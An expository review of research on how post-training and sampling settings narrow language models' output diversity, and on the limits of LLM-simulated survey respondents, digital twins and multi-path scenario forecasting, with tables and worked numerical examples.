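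However, the more probable of two equally correct responses may also be clearer or better organised, in which case part of the measured α reflects a sensible preference.

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π\*(*y*) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)<sup>γ</sup> · exp(r<sub>true</sub>(*y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Raising probabilities to the power γ is the same as setting the temperature to 1/γ. If the three answers from before are equally good and α equals β, then γ is 2 and the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, as they do at a temperature of 0.5. The answers become this concentrated even though the model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, so collecting more ratings from people with the same taste wouldn't help. The bias matters most when many answers are equally good, which is the case for most questions of opinion.

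The strength of the effect in practice is less certain. The estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale corresponds to only 0.0057 in the formula. With β at 0.01, γ would then be 1.57, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.64.

### Where in post-training the variety disappears

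Post-training often has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate chosen responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, and has the same optimum as the formula above. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which often rewards results that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a maths problem.

Early evidence suggested that learning from human preferences makes a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that such training reduced diversity in summaries but made no meaningful difference in instruction following. In 2025, West and Potts found that base models beat aligned ones at randomness and creativity.

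Neither result shows what each training stage contributes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines this using Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after every stage. The researchers followed three training routes from the same base model. The Think version first learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on responses from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers generated 16 outputs and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning.

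| Change in diversity, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% | no such stage |
| DPO | −4% | −23% | no such stage |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% | −7% |
| Diversity left at the end | 38% | 34% | 93% |

The two fully trained versions end up with almost the same variety in their answers. Both lose the most variety in supervised fine-tuning, but the Think version loses far more at that stage and the Instruct version loses much more in DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the fine-tuning data. A model trained to imitate two similar teacher models learns their narrow range, which leaves DPO little to remove. Broader data restored a median of 40% of the variety the Think model had lost in fine-tuning. All three training routes belong to one small model, so the results don't show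 how the stages compare in models from other developers. The routes also differ in more than the variety of their fine-tuning data.

Two other findings make it plausible that the answer depends on the data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced an open model's habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

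On story prompts, variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A check for repeated wording would have missed this loss. Across all tasks, the 16 outputs amounted to about 3.4 distinct answers before post-training and 1.8 afterward. Making the Think model answer without first writing out its reasoning did not restore the variety.

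Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but 57% to 64% remained in maths. The loss was among the largest on opinion questions, which have few wrong answers to exclude. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity.

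These measures can't identify which views disappeared. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) gives an example of a default that crowds out alternatives. When asked for a love story about a nurse, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when the opening words made the nurse male, the model sometimes twisted the story to make the nurse a woman.

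The results for reinforcement learning fit poorly with the simplest version of the theory. RL-Zero was trained without a penalty for diverging from the reference model, yet it kept 93% of the base model's diversity. One likely reason is that training stopped well before the optimum. Another is that when many answers earn the same top reward, favouring some over others doesn't increase the reward. The RL-Zero versions were also much less reliable, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think.

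Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can still remove useful alternatives. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a frequent pattern in which a trained model solves more problems than before on a single attempt but fewer when it has many. The model has become more reliable on its preferred solutions and less likely to find others.

Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for every model, the same settings that removed the third answer in the decoding example. The base model's developers recommend a temperature of 1, so the study probably understates how varied that model's answers are.

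### Valid answers with the wrong probabilities

Banayeeanzade and colleagues look for the loss in the probabilities of individual tokens. They call a token valid if it can lead to an acceptable answer, and describe two ways the probabilities go wrong. In a failure of order calibration, some invalid tokens rank above valid ones. In a failure of shape calibration, a few valid tokens have far too much of the probability.

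To test a model's ranking of tokens, the researchers forced it to continue a text with one candidate token after another, let it finish greedily each time, and had a language model judge the results. The judge agreed with human labels about 81% of the time. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B continued a story that began with "In". The token ranked 201st led to a good story set in Obsidian City, and the one ranked 35,007th led to a good story set in Darth Vader's castle. The token ranked 208th produced the non-word "Ineeded". A cut-off after 100 tokens excludes both good stories, and a cut-off late enough to include the Darth Vader story also lets in "Ineeded" and many other errors.

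Excluding even a few valid continuations at each step can rule out most valid texts over a long output. If a cut-off keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, the model can still produce only 12% of the valid texts. When the researchers allowed only valid tokens for the first two steps and then let the model continue as usual, the average difference in meaning between outputs rose to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, the best cut-off rule. Results varied widely around both averages, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

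The shape of a model's answer distribution is easiest to test when every valid answer should be equally likely. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for a few random digits, a small number of sequences were orders of magnitude more probable than the rest. Raising the temperature made the rare sequences more likely, but it also made the model increasingly likely to produce text that wasn't a list of digits.

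They also prove a limit for a simplified model in which valid tokens rank above invalid ones and probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If nearly every output has to be valid, each step that offers a choice cuts diversity roughly in half or more. After ten such steps, the model effectively draws on no more than about a thousandth of the valid answers.

They found these problems in 14 models, and larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better. But their definition of diversity treats all valid answers as equally desirable, which is right for random digits but wrong for car ownership, where an even split would be over-dispersed. The work also does not identify which stage of training distorts the probabilities, so it is compatible with both the explanation based on rewards and the one based on data.

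### Missing knowledge and unexpressed knowledge

A model's answers can be more varied than people's. On a set of programming problems, Skobelev and colleagues found collision ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 in four models before fine-tuning, where a ratio below 1 means that the model's answers were more varied.

Too much spread in a model's answers can reflect a lack of information. Suppose 90% of people choose the same one of five answers, and the rest divide evenly among the other four. A model with no information might give each answer a 20% chance. Two of its answers would then match 20% of the time, while two people's answers would match 81% of the time. A model that lacks information can also be too concentrated, if it puts nearly all its probability on one wrong answer. The spread alone therefore doesn't show whether a model lacks information about the distribution or has it but fails to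 express it.

A more informative test is to ask the model to describe a distribution, then draw answers from it in separate calls. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that the answers differ widely from the descriptions. On prompts where every option should have been equally likely, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. For some prompts, the model's scores for two options differed by more than 14 on a natural-log scale, which makes the higher-scoring option over a million times as likely as the other. Even a temperature of 2 would leave it about 1,100 times as likely. The paper traces the failure to the post-training that teaches models to follow instructions.

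Interventions that add no new data also suggest that alternative answers survive post-training. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) rescaled a small share of the weights in six open models, which reduced mode collapse in three tests of creativity. Verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities, also recovers some of the lost variety. But the added variety may not match the variety in a population, and neither method can supply facts about that population that the model never learned. If the model's description of the distribution is also wrong, the user needs data from the population.

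A correct description of a population is only limited evidence that a model can predict the details. The model may reproduce a published figure, such as 67% car ownership in a town, without any information about how ownership differs between the suburbs and the centre or how it relates to driving to work. To check, a user has to ask about those groups and combinations too and compare the answers with real data.

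## Simulated populations: too little variety and too much consistency

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of people and had it answer American surveys as those people. Its answers reproduced attitude patterns from the real surveys. A year later, Bisbee and colleagues reported that such answers vary too little and change with the wording of the prompt and the date the model is run. *Answering the persona, not the person* argues that both findings can be true. A group's average answer depends mainly on what a description predicts about people, but the spread of answers within the group also depends on everything the description leaves out.

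Totals can also look right because errors cancel out. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) describes an earlier test by the survey company Verasight in which simulated samples came within four percentage points of the real figures on frequently asked political questions, despite many errors in individual subgroups.

### Less spread, mostly in the right places

Recent models still produce too little variation. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, compared six of them with 93,901 World Values Survey respondents from 66 countries and territories. Each model received around 40 details about each person, such as age, occupation, trust in the police and the household's place on a ten-step income scale. It then predicted the person's life satisfaction from 1 to 10. Powdthavee calculated the standard deviation of life satisfaction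 within each of the ten income groups and averaged the results.

| Source | Average standard deviation within income groups | Loss compared with humans | Change in spread per income step, relative to the source's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 2.17 | – | −4.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% | −6.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% | −7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% | −4.8% |
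| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.94 | 56% | −7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% | −4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% | −8.7% |

The loss is larger when measured as variance. Within income groups, GPT-5.6 Luna kept roughly 16% of the human variance and Gemini 3.8 Flash kept roughly 57%.

The instructions probably explain part of this. The models had to answer "as that person would most likely answer it", which means giving a best guess. By the law of total variance, a set of best guesses leaves out the variation that the profiles can't predict. Two ordinary regression models that Powdthavee fitted to the survey also compressed the spread. Each language model gave only one prediction per profile, at default settings that may differ between providers, so the study can't show how much the answers would have varied if the prompt had asked for a random draw. This also makes the ranking of the models in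 the table uncertain.

Powdthavee's main finding partly supports the use of such data. If a model shrinks the spread of every group by the same proportion, its answers still show which groups vary most. Among the human respondents, poorer people differ more from one another than richer people do. The standard deviation is about 45% above average on the lowest income step, 15% below it on the seventh, and close to average on the highest. For Claude Sonnet 5, it is 58% above the model's own average on the lowest step, 17% below on the seventh, and 22% above on the highest. All six models reproduce the general decline in spread as income rises and the increase at the highest incomes. None matches the human pattern exactly, and four exaggerate the decline.

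The stated income does not produce this pattern. Powdthavee took 2,000 of the profiles and gave each of them all ten income positions. Claude's predicted satisfaction rose by 0.154 points per step, but the spread of its predictions did not steadily decline. When Powdthavee removed income from the profiles, the original decline in spread hardly changed. The decline seems to come from the other details, which distinguish poorer people from one another more than they distinguish richer people. Best guesses would show this pattern because they vary within a group only as much as the profiles do. The two regression models also showed much of it.

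The defence doesn't apply to the tails of the distribution. The models broadly identified the income groups in which very low scores (3 or less) and very high scores (8 or more) are common, but often got their frequency wrong. They were also only moderately good at ranking countries by how steeply the spread of scores falls as income rises, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. A charity could use such predictions to decide which groups to interview, but not to estimate how many people in them are very dissatisfied.

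### A shifted average is a separate error

The profiles in Powdthavee's study came from real people. Companies and researchers without such data often let a model write the personas too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how this affects simulated American elections. They compared four kinds of persona. The simplest contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data without a model. For the second, a model added details such as income and occupation, chosen from fixed categories. The third also had subjective details such as political affiliation and leisure tastes, and the fourth was a free-form description. The researchers generated 1,000 personas of each kind per state and asked a model how each would vote.

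When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered for them, the plainest personas came closest to the actual 2024 election result. Adding more model-written detail moved the simulated vote left, until every state voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed a similar drift, although those results were presumably in the training text. The drift also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another answered. Prompts that encouraged neutrality made no substantial difference.

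Outside voting, more detailed personas were also more likely to choose an environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could show which way the answers shifted but not how far they were from the truth.

An average can move this far without much loss of spread. Suppose 48% of a state's voters choose the Democrats and a simulation gives 58%. The variance is 0.250 in the real state and 0.244 in the simulated one. The simulated voters differ from one another almost as much as they should, but the Democrats win a state they actually lost. Spread can also disappear while the average barely moves. In the earlier example of 600 and 400 people, modal answers left the total nearly right but erased all disagreement within each group.

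The two errors need different corrections. Suppose 40 in 100 people who fit a short outline vote Democratic, but a model that expands the outline into full personas makes 60 in 100 of them Democratic voters. A second model that answers perfectly for every persona will produce a figure of 60%, and drawing more answers will only make that figure more precise. Raising the temperature would move it towards 50%, which is still wrong, and would make some personas vote against their description. Correcting it requires outside information, such as data on how many people of each kind vote for each party.

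### Purchases, experiments and life histories

Opinion surveys don't show whether models simulate behaviour any better. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, which is unlikely to be in the models' training data. In it, 52 people in their twenties imagined shopping for instant noodles under 12 conditions, each combining one of three brands with one of four promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift. They said whether they would buy, which brand and how many packs. Ten models answered the same questions for profiles of these people.

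The researchers compared the models with a deliberately crude baseline that pools all the human answers and predicts that same distribution for every condition. For the number of packs, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of packs by which answers would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. The baseline was 0.64 packs from the human answers on average, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 1.47 away. A second baseline, which predicts that everybody buys the average number for their condition, was 2.67 away, and two of the ten models were further away still.

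No model beat the pooled baseline on whether people would buy at all. People bought in about 95% of cases, and four models answered yes every time, just as best guesses made every resident of the town a car owner. On choice of brand, half of the models came closer to the human distribution than the pooled baseline did, and the best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, cut the error by about four fifths. The models may have done better on brands partly because the prompt stated each person's usual preferences as percentages, for example 50% for one brand, 30% for another and 20% for the third. The prompt therefore gave the models much of the variation in brands, but they had to supply most of the variation in quantity themselves.

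The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the baseline comes from the same answers that serve as the standard, and the promotions changed people's purchases only modestly. A baseline that ignores promotions would do worse if their effect were large. Still, the result shows that a model can respond plausibly to a promotion and yet give a less accurate picture of how many packs people buy than the overall figures alone.

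Averages can fail to show this lack of variety in other settings too. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, reran nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order, with GPT-4 and other models of that period. The models often reproduced the effect an experiment had tested, but their answers frequently lacked the spread, tails and separate peaks of the human answers.

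Simulated answers can have a realistic spread and still give inaccurate estimates of an experiment's effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared the realism of simulated answers with the accuracy of the effects estimated from those same answers, using three models and an experiment with 59,508 participants from 62 countries. The two were only weakly correlated. Choosing the models, prompts and target populations with the most realistic answers could even make the estimated effects less accurate. Anyone who simulates an experiment therefore has to check the estimated effects against human data.

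In the widest comparison, *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models against seven surveys, four of which follow the same people over time. They examined how single variables are distributed, how pairs of variables are related, how several variables together predict outcomes, the order of life events such as marriage, and how that order relates to people's other characteristics. When the prompts contained little information, the models tended to reduce a varied population to a few simple types.

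Powdthavee describes that result in more detail. Individual variables in the generated data varied too little, while the links between variables were often stronger than in the human data.

### Opinions that fit together too well

Political scientists have long known that most people's opinions are only loosely connected. In 1964, Philip Converse argued that consistent ideologies are found mainly among people who follow politics closely, while others form their views issue by issue. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested whether simulated respondents' opinions are as loosely connected. It used three American surveys with questions on subjects as different as climate policy, taxes, abortion and the care of veterans. Each persona listed a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

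Across the three surveys, simulated answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as human answers, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. The table shows results for the only survey tested with all three models. The last column gives the human floor across the surveys, which is the range a second sample of real people would produce.

| Ratio to the human value | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol | Two human samples |
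|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on different issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 | 0.98–1.08 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 | 0.98–1.09 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 | 1.01–1.20 |

GPT-6.1 Sol is the most extreme on every measure, but the procedure may explain part of this. It answered all the questions for a persona in one go, so it could keep later answers consistent with earlier ones, while the two smaller models answered each question separately.

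Too little variety within a party and too much consistency across issues can come from the same error. Suppose two parties are equally large, and 60% of one party's supporters and 40% of the other's say yes to each of two unrelated questions. If the two answers are independent within each party, party explains 4% of the variance in each answer, and the correlation between the answers is 0.04. A temperature of 0.5 changes the 60% and 40% to about 69% and 31%, which raises the variance explained to about 15% and the correlation to about 0.15. If every simulated person gives their party's modal answer, party explains all the variance, as group membership did for the 600 and 400 people, and anyone who knows a person's answer to one question also knows their answer to the other.

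Adjusting the totals doesn't solve this. When Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers so that every question had the right national distribution, the correlations between issues in this survey were still 1.5 times the human level with Qwen and 2.4 times with Gemma. Fitting the distribution separately within each party removes the exaggerated gap between the parties, but it can't add differences within a party that the personas lacked.

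### Why adding randomness makes people unstable

Raising the temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or adding a life story to each persona makes the answers more random, which lowers the correlations. But random answers change when the same question is asked again, whereas real people mostly repeat their earlier answer.

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between a group's answers to a question and the same people's answers to it on a later occasion. Suppose each answer consists of a settled view and a passing fluctuation that is independent for every question and occasion. If two questions are equally reliable, then

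observed correlation between the questions = correlation between the settled views × reliability

Suppose real answers to two questions correlate at 0.2 and have a reliability of 0.8. People's settled views then correlate at 0.25. If the simulated answers have the same reliability but correlate at 0.4, the simulated people's settled views correlate at 0.5. Adding randomness to the simulated answers can lower their correlation to 0.2, but only by cutting their reliability to 0.4. The simulated people's settled views still correlate twice as strongly as real people's, and they now change their answers far too often.

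Bang and colleagues could check this because most people in one of their surveys had answered the same questions again ten days later. They tried seven common approaches with Qwen, tuning each to balance errors in the correlations against errors in reliability. The simulated people still reached only 33% to 59% of human reliability. Between the two interviews, 8.1% of real respondents' answers crossed the scale's midpoint, compared with 14.9% to 18.1% of simulated respondents' answers. A company that tested an advertisement on such a panel would see about twice the normal movement in opinion even if the advertisement had no effect.

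Gemma, whose probabilities are more concentrated, had the opposite problem. With six of the seven approaches, its reliability stayed between 85% and 98% of the human level, but correlations between issues remained 1.7 to 2 times the human level. The seventh approach replaced each profile with a life story that the model had written without seeing the profile. This brought the correlations below the human level, and reliability fell to 61%.

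Making Qwen's answers consistent again by sharpening the probabilities didn't help either. When reliability was close to the human level, nearly everyone in a party gave the same pattern of answers, and the errors in the correlations grew.

### Giving each simulated person lasting differences

Bang and colleagues instead put the randomness into the persona. A single random draw sets how a simulated person differs from the rest of their party, and that difference stays the same in every answer. The method has four steps.

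1. A program draws several hidden traits for each persona at random and writes them into its description. One is political engagement, which is high for 25% of personas, middling for 35% and low for 40%. Then come the importance of six values, such as tradition, security and personal success. Finally, the description states for each issue whether the person is more liberal, more conservative or about the same as most people who share their general politics.
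2. The model reads the description and a survey question. The researchers record its probability for every answer option.
3. They sharpen these probabilities with a temperature of 0.15, so that a person who answers twice usually gives the same answer. This raises a 60% chance of one of two answers to about 94%.
4. They adjust the answers of the whole population to match published results for each question, either for the country or for each party. The adjustment keeps the order of the personas, so that someone who leaned further towards one end of the scale than another person still does.

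Following Converse, the method ties the differences on particular issues to engagement. Highly engaged personas state none. For the others, the program draws a number from a standard normal distribution for each issue, and applies wider or narrower cut-offs:

| Engagement | About the same as their own side | Somewhat different | Noticeably different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 48% | 47% | 5% |
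| Low | 19% | 34% | 47% |

One persona, for example, is a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics. He is somewhat more conservative on climate policy than others who share his general politics, noticeably more conservative on taxes, and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks.

Sharpening removes much less variety here than it did with the plain personas, because simulated people within a party now have different most likely answers. With Qwen on the survey that had a second interview, reliability reached 95% of the human level, and the correlation between issues was 1.10 times the human value, close to the human floor of 1.06. Only 7.4% of answers crossed the midpoint when the simulated people answered again.

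To compare methods fairly, Bang and colleagues set each to 90% of human reliability and measured the overall difference between the simulated and human correlations. The new method had the smallest error in all six combinations of two models and three surveys. On the survey with the second interview, its error with Qwen was 1.65, against 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 for a second sample of real people. The added length of the description didn't explain the improvement, since descriptions with hobbies and routines instead of political traits gave an error of 2.10 with Qwen.

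The language model's own contribution is less clear. The researchers also applied the same random traits as simple numerical shifts to the plain personas' answers, without showing the traits to the model. At human-level reliability, this gave an error of 1.74 with Qwen, so most of the improvement came from the traits themselves. With Gemma, the error was 2.46, compared with 1.70 when the model read the traits, so the model's ability to turn traits into coherent answers was an important part of the improvement.

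Several problems remain. Gemma's simulated people are now too stable, with only 0.4% of answers crossing the midpoint. The researchers couldn't sharpen GPT-6.1 Sol's answers because its probabilities aren't available. The method did better than the alternatives when they matched only national results, but worse when they matched each party's results. It can also overcorrect. In the General Social Survey, matching only national results left the gap between the parties at 65% of its real size with Qwen and 76% with Gemma.

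Simulated people also react too strongly to messages. In one experiment, a news-style text shifted real respondents' views on the topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Qwen's plain personas shifted by 0.64 and its new ones by 0.39 to 0.48. For Gemma, the shift was 0.45 with the plain personas and 0.31 with the new ones.

The traits are random, so the method makes the simulated public more believable but adds no information about any particular person. All three surveys are also American and political. Party may matter less in other countries or for other questions, and someone would then have to choose different traits. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) instead trains on survey data to learn which answers occur together, but it too falls short of a second human sample.

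### What data about real people add

Better information about individuals should reduce the need to invent differences between them, provided the model uses it properly. *Answering the persona, not the person* tested this with data on 14,000 people from 28 countries in the European Social Survey. In it, Suchecki and Florès built a persona from each person's characteristics and values, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions that the person had also answered.

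The persona predicted about 19% of the variance in the people's answers. Measured against that same human variance, it accounted for 62% with Gemini and 47% with GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. It can occur with little under-dispersion, as it did with Gemini. The persona accounted for 69.5% of Gemini's own variance, which implies that Gemini's answers had almost 90% of the human variance in total. An analyst who looked only at the overall spread would find little wrong, even though the persona accounted for a much larger share of it than it did in people.

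The two models' answers were much like guesses based on the profile. They correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer for a profile, compared with only 0.44 for real people's answers. The models' answers correlated at just 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the person behind the persona. If Gemini's answers contained no information about the person beyond the profile, that correlation would be expected to equal the product of Gemini's and real people's correlations with the profile average, 0.59 × 0.44, or about 0.26. Gemini's answers therefore contained hardly any information about the individual beyond what the profile gave.

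Suchecki and Florès also ran the same prompts again, but this did not restore the missing individuality. The variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among real people that the persona couldn't predict. Across the 15 questions, human answers varied in nearly ten independent ways and the simulated answers in about five. The models relied heavily on a few persona details, especially personal values and whichever detail was closest in meaning to the question. Removing the three most influential details roughly halved the variation that the persona explained, and the models then relied on a few of the remaining ones.

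Some researchers give the model far more information about each person to create what is often called a digital twin, a simulated respondent meant to answer new questions as that person would. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, summarise the mixed results so far. Peng and colleagues tested twins built from long questionnaires on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the real people, and varied less than human answers on 154 of the outcomes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, accuracy was 0.748 with the full questionnaire, 0.746 with 14 demographic details and 0.734 with no information about the person, so almost all of the accuracy came from knowing how people usually answer.

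Park and colleagues had more success with twins based on two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. They divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person answered the same questions two weeks apart, so a score of 1 means the twin predicts the person's answers as well as the person repeats them. The interview-based twins scored 0.83 on General Social Survey questions, and adding survey answers raised this to 0.86. Twins with only demographic information scored 0.74.

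Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. Using three open models, they predicted 183 answers per person from up to 766 others. The average correlation with the real people's answers rose from 0.29 with basic demographic details to 0.51 with all the available answers. The best combination of model and method reached 0.59, about three times the figure of Peng and colleagues. Accuracy improved most on questions where many people did not give the usual answer.

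The subject matter may explain part of the difference. Many of the German questions concern jobs, income, housing and migration, where one fact often follows from others. Attitudes, values and personality made up less than 4% of the questions the twins had to answer. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that each answer in the German survey reveals more about the individual than the personality and cognitive tests Peng and colleagues used.

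Kinzinger and Hartmann also measured spread, by dividing the twins' standard deviation by that of the real people for each question. The ratio averaged 0.88 for Gemma 4, 0.99 for Qwen 3 and 1.07 for Ministral 3. An average near 1 can hide too much spread on some questions and too little on others. Detailed personal data weren't needed for an average near 1. Across all three models, the ratio was already 0.98 when the twins had only basic demographic details, and it rose to 1.09 with everything included. In this study, the personal data made it more likely that a high or low answer came from the twin of a person who had really given one, but did not restore missing spread.

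## Scenarios and simulations that unfold over time

Each event in a scenario shapes the ones that follow, whereas a wrong answer in a survey doesn't affect the other respondents' answers. Suppose a writer or a language model builds a ten-step story by always adding the most likely next event, and each event has an 80% chance given the story so far. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. If the chance of a surprise is 20% at every step, whatever came before, a real sequence of ten steps contains two surprises on average, while the story contains none.

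The missing surprises also distort what comes later. A story without a recession in its third year also omits the bankruptcies or change of government that a recession might cause. Each new step is the most likely continuation of an unusually smooth past, so the story drifts further from a typical future. Longer stories make this worse. If each of 30 steps has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that they all happen is about 1 in 800, and the story leaves out six surprises on average.

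### One path, a median or many paths

Suppose an economy grows by 3% in a good year and shrinks by 2% in a bad one, and each year has an independent 20% chance of being bad. A forecaster can describe the next ten years in three ways:

| Forecast | What it gives | Result after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Modal scenario | The single most likely path | 34% growth, no bad years |
| Median forecast | The middle value of all possible outcomes | 22% growth, as with two bad years |
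| Sampled paths | Many paths, each drawn at random | No bad years in 11% of paths, three or more in 32% |

The modal scenario helps check whether a plan works when nothing unusual happens, and it gives people a concrete story to discuss. The median is better for a single quantity, such as the size of the economy in year ten. But a line drawn through the medians for each year isn't a likely path. In this example the line drops in years four and nine, although a bad year is no more likely then than in any other year.

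Only the sampled paths show how often a plan fails. A fund that can survive two bad years but not three looks safe in both the modal scenario and the median forecast, but it fails in 32% of the sampled paths.

This depends on the probabilities being right. If a language model chooses between a good and a bad year with a single token, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of a bad year from 20% to about 6%. More than half of the paths then contain no bad year, and the fund seems to fail in only 2% of all paths, so the user misses most of the risk even with hundreds of different paths.

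### A future history written year by year

People also write scenarios one step at a time. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on to 2026. He knew of no other path that was equally detailed and clearly more plausible. He admitted that several steps seemed implausible to him but that he could think of nothing better, and he expected the real world to diverge quickly from his scenario.

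Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the story with its author, Daniel Kokotajlo. It was more accurate than Kokotajlo had expected. He correctly predicted a struggle between the United States and China over chips, although he placed it two years too late. He also predicted that developers would turn from making models bigger to letting them work longer before answering, and that AI assistants would become useful in 2026. He was wrong that the chip shortage would ease in 2024. Even passing details can be wrong, such as the mention of Kamala Harris's election in the part about 2024.

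A wrong step in a scenario does less damage when other routes lead to the same result, as two of the story's larger misses show. In the story, AI propaganda grows quickly in 2024 and has split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026. Kokotajlo now thinks he was probably wrong about the propaganda, though he remains uncertain, and the split that depended on it did not happen. The story also has AI assistants emerging from models trained to play the board game Diplomacy. Developers actually trained them on mathematics, coding and web research, but the assistants still arrived roughly on time.

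Kokotajlo told Collier that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that he sees such stories as a complement to ordinary forecasts. Even if a story doesn't come true, writing it can reveal that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed, and can raise questions nobody had asked. But a single story can't show how likely its alternatives were, even if it does come true.

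### Asking for several futures

A model can instead list several ways a situation might develop. Chang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting*, trained two small models to do this with a method called SCATTER. Each response contains ten hypotheses about what will happen next in a news story. SCATTER rewards a model for hypotheses that are similar in meaning to what happened, for differences between hypotheses in the same response, and for differences between responses to the same question. The two rewards for diversity count for less when the hypotheses are far from the real outcome, so a model gains little by inventing bizarre events.

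The table shows the results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, on a set of questions from the same source as its training data.

| Version of the model | Finds a correct outcome in one response | Finds one in 16 responses | Hypotheses that are valid and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 6.0% | 25.9% | 5.1% |
| Rewarded only for validity | 11.8% | 25.7% | 0.9% |
| SCATTER | 8.6% | 30.3% | 9.1% |

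Rewarding only validity nearly doubled the success rate of a single response but didn't improve the success rate across 16 responses, because the model kept repeating itself. SCATTER was somewhat less accurate in single responses but covered more outcomes overall. On a second dataset, it raised the 16-response success rate from 32% to 36% with Qwen but lowered it from 33% to 26% with Llama 3.2, so the gain doesn't always carry over to new questions.

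A hypothesis also counts as valid in this training only if it resembles something that happened, so a plausible event that narrowly failed to occur receives little reward. The listed hypotheses have no probabilities attached, so a future with a 60% chance may appear beside one with a 1% chance. The list helps a planner notice what could happen, but to estimate how often a plan would fail, the planner still has to assign probabilities that are at least consistent with one another.

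### Shared causes and copying

Many simulations follow a whole population through time, and their results depend on how people's actions are linked. Suppose each of 100 traders has a 10% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, about ten sell on a typical day, and the chance that 30 or more sell is about 1 in 40 million. Now suppose bad news arrives on one day in 20 and raises everyone's chance of selling to 48%, while on other days the chance is 8%. Each trader still sells on 10% of days, but 30 or more sell on about one day in 20.

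If the model always gives the most likely answer for each trader, the result again depends on whether the chance of selling is above or below 50%. At 48%, nobody ever sells and the simulation has no crashes. At 52%, all 100 simulated traders sell together, nearly twice as many as in reality.

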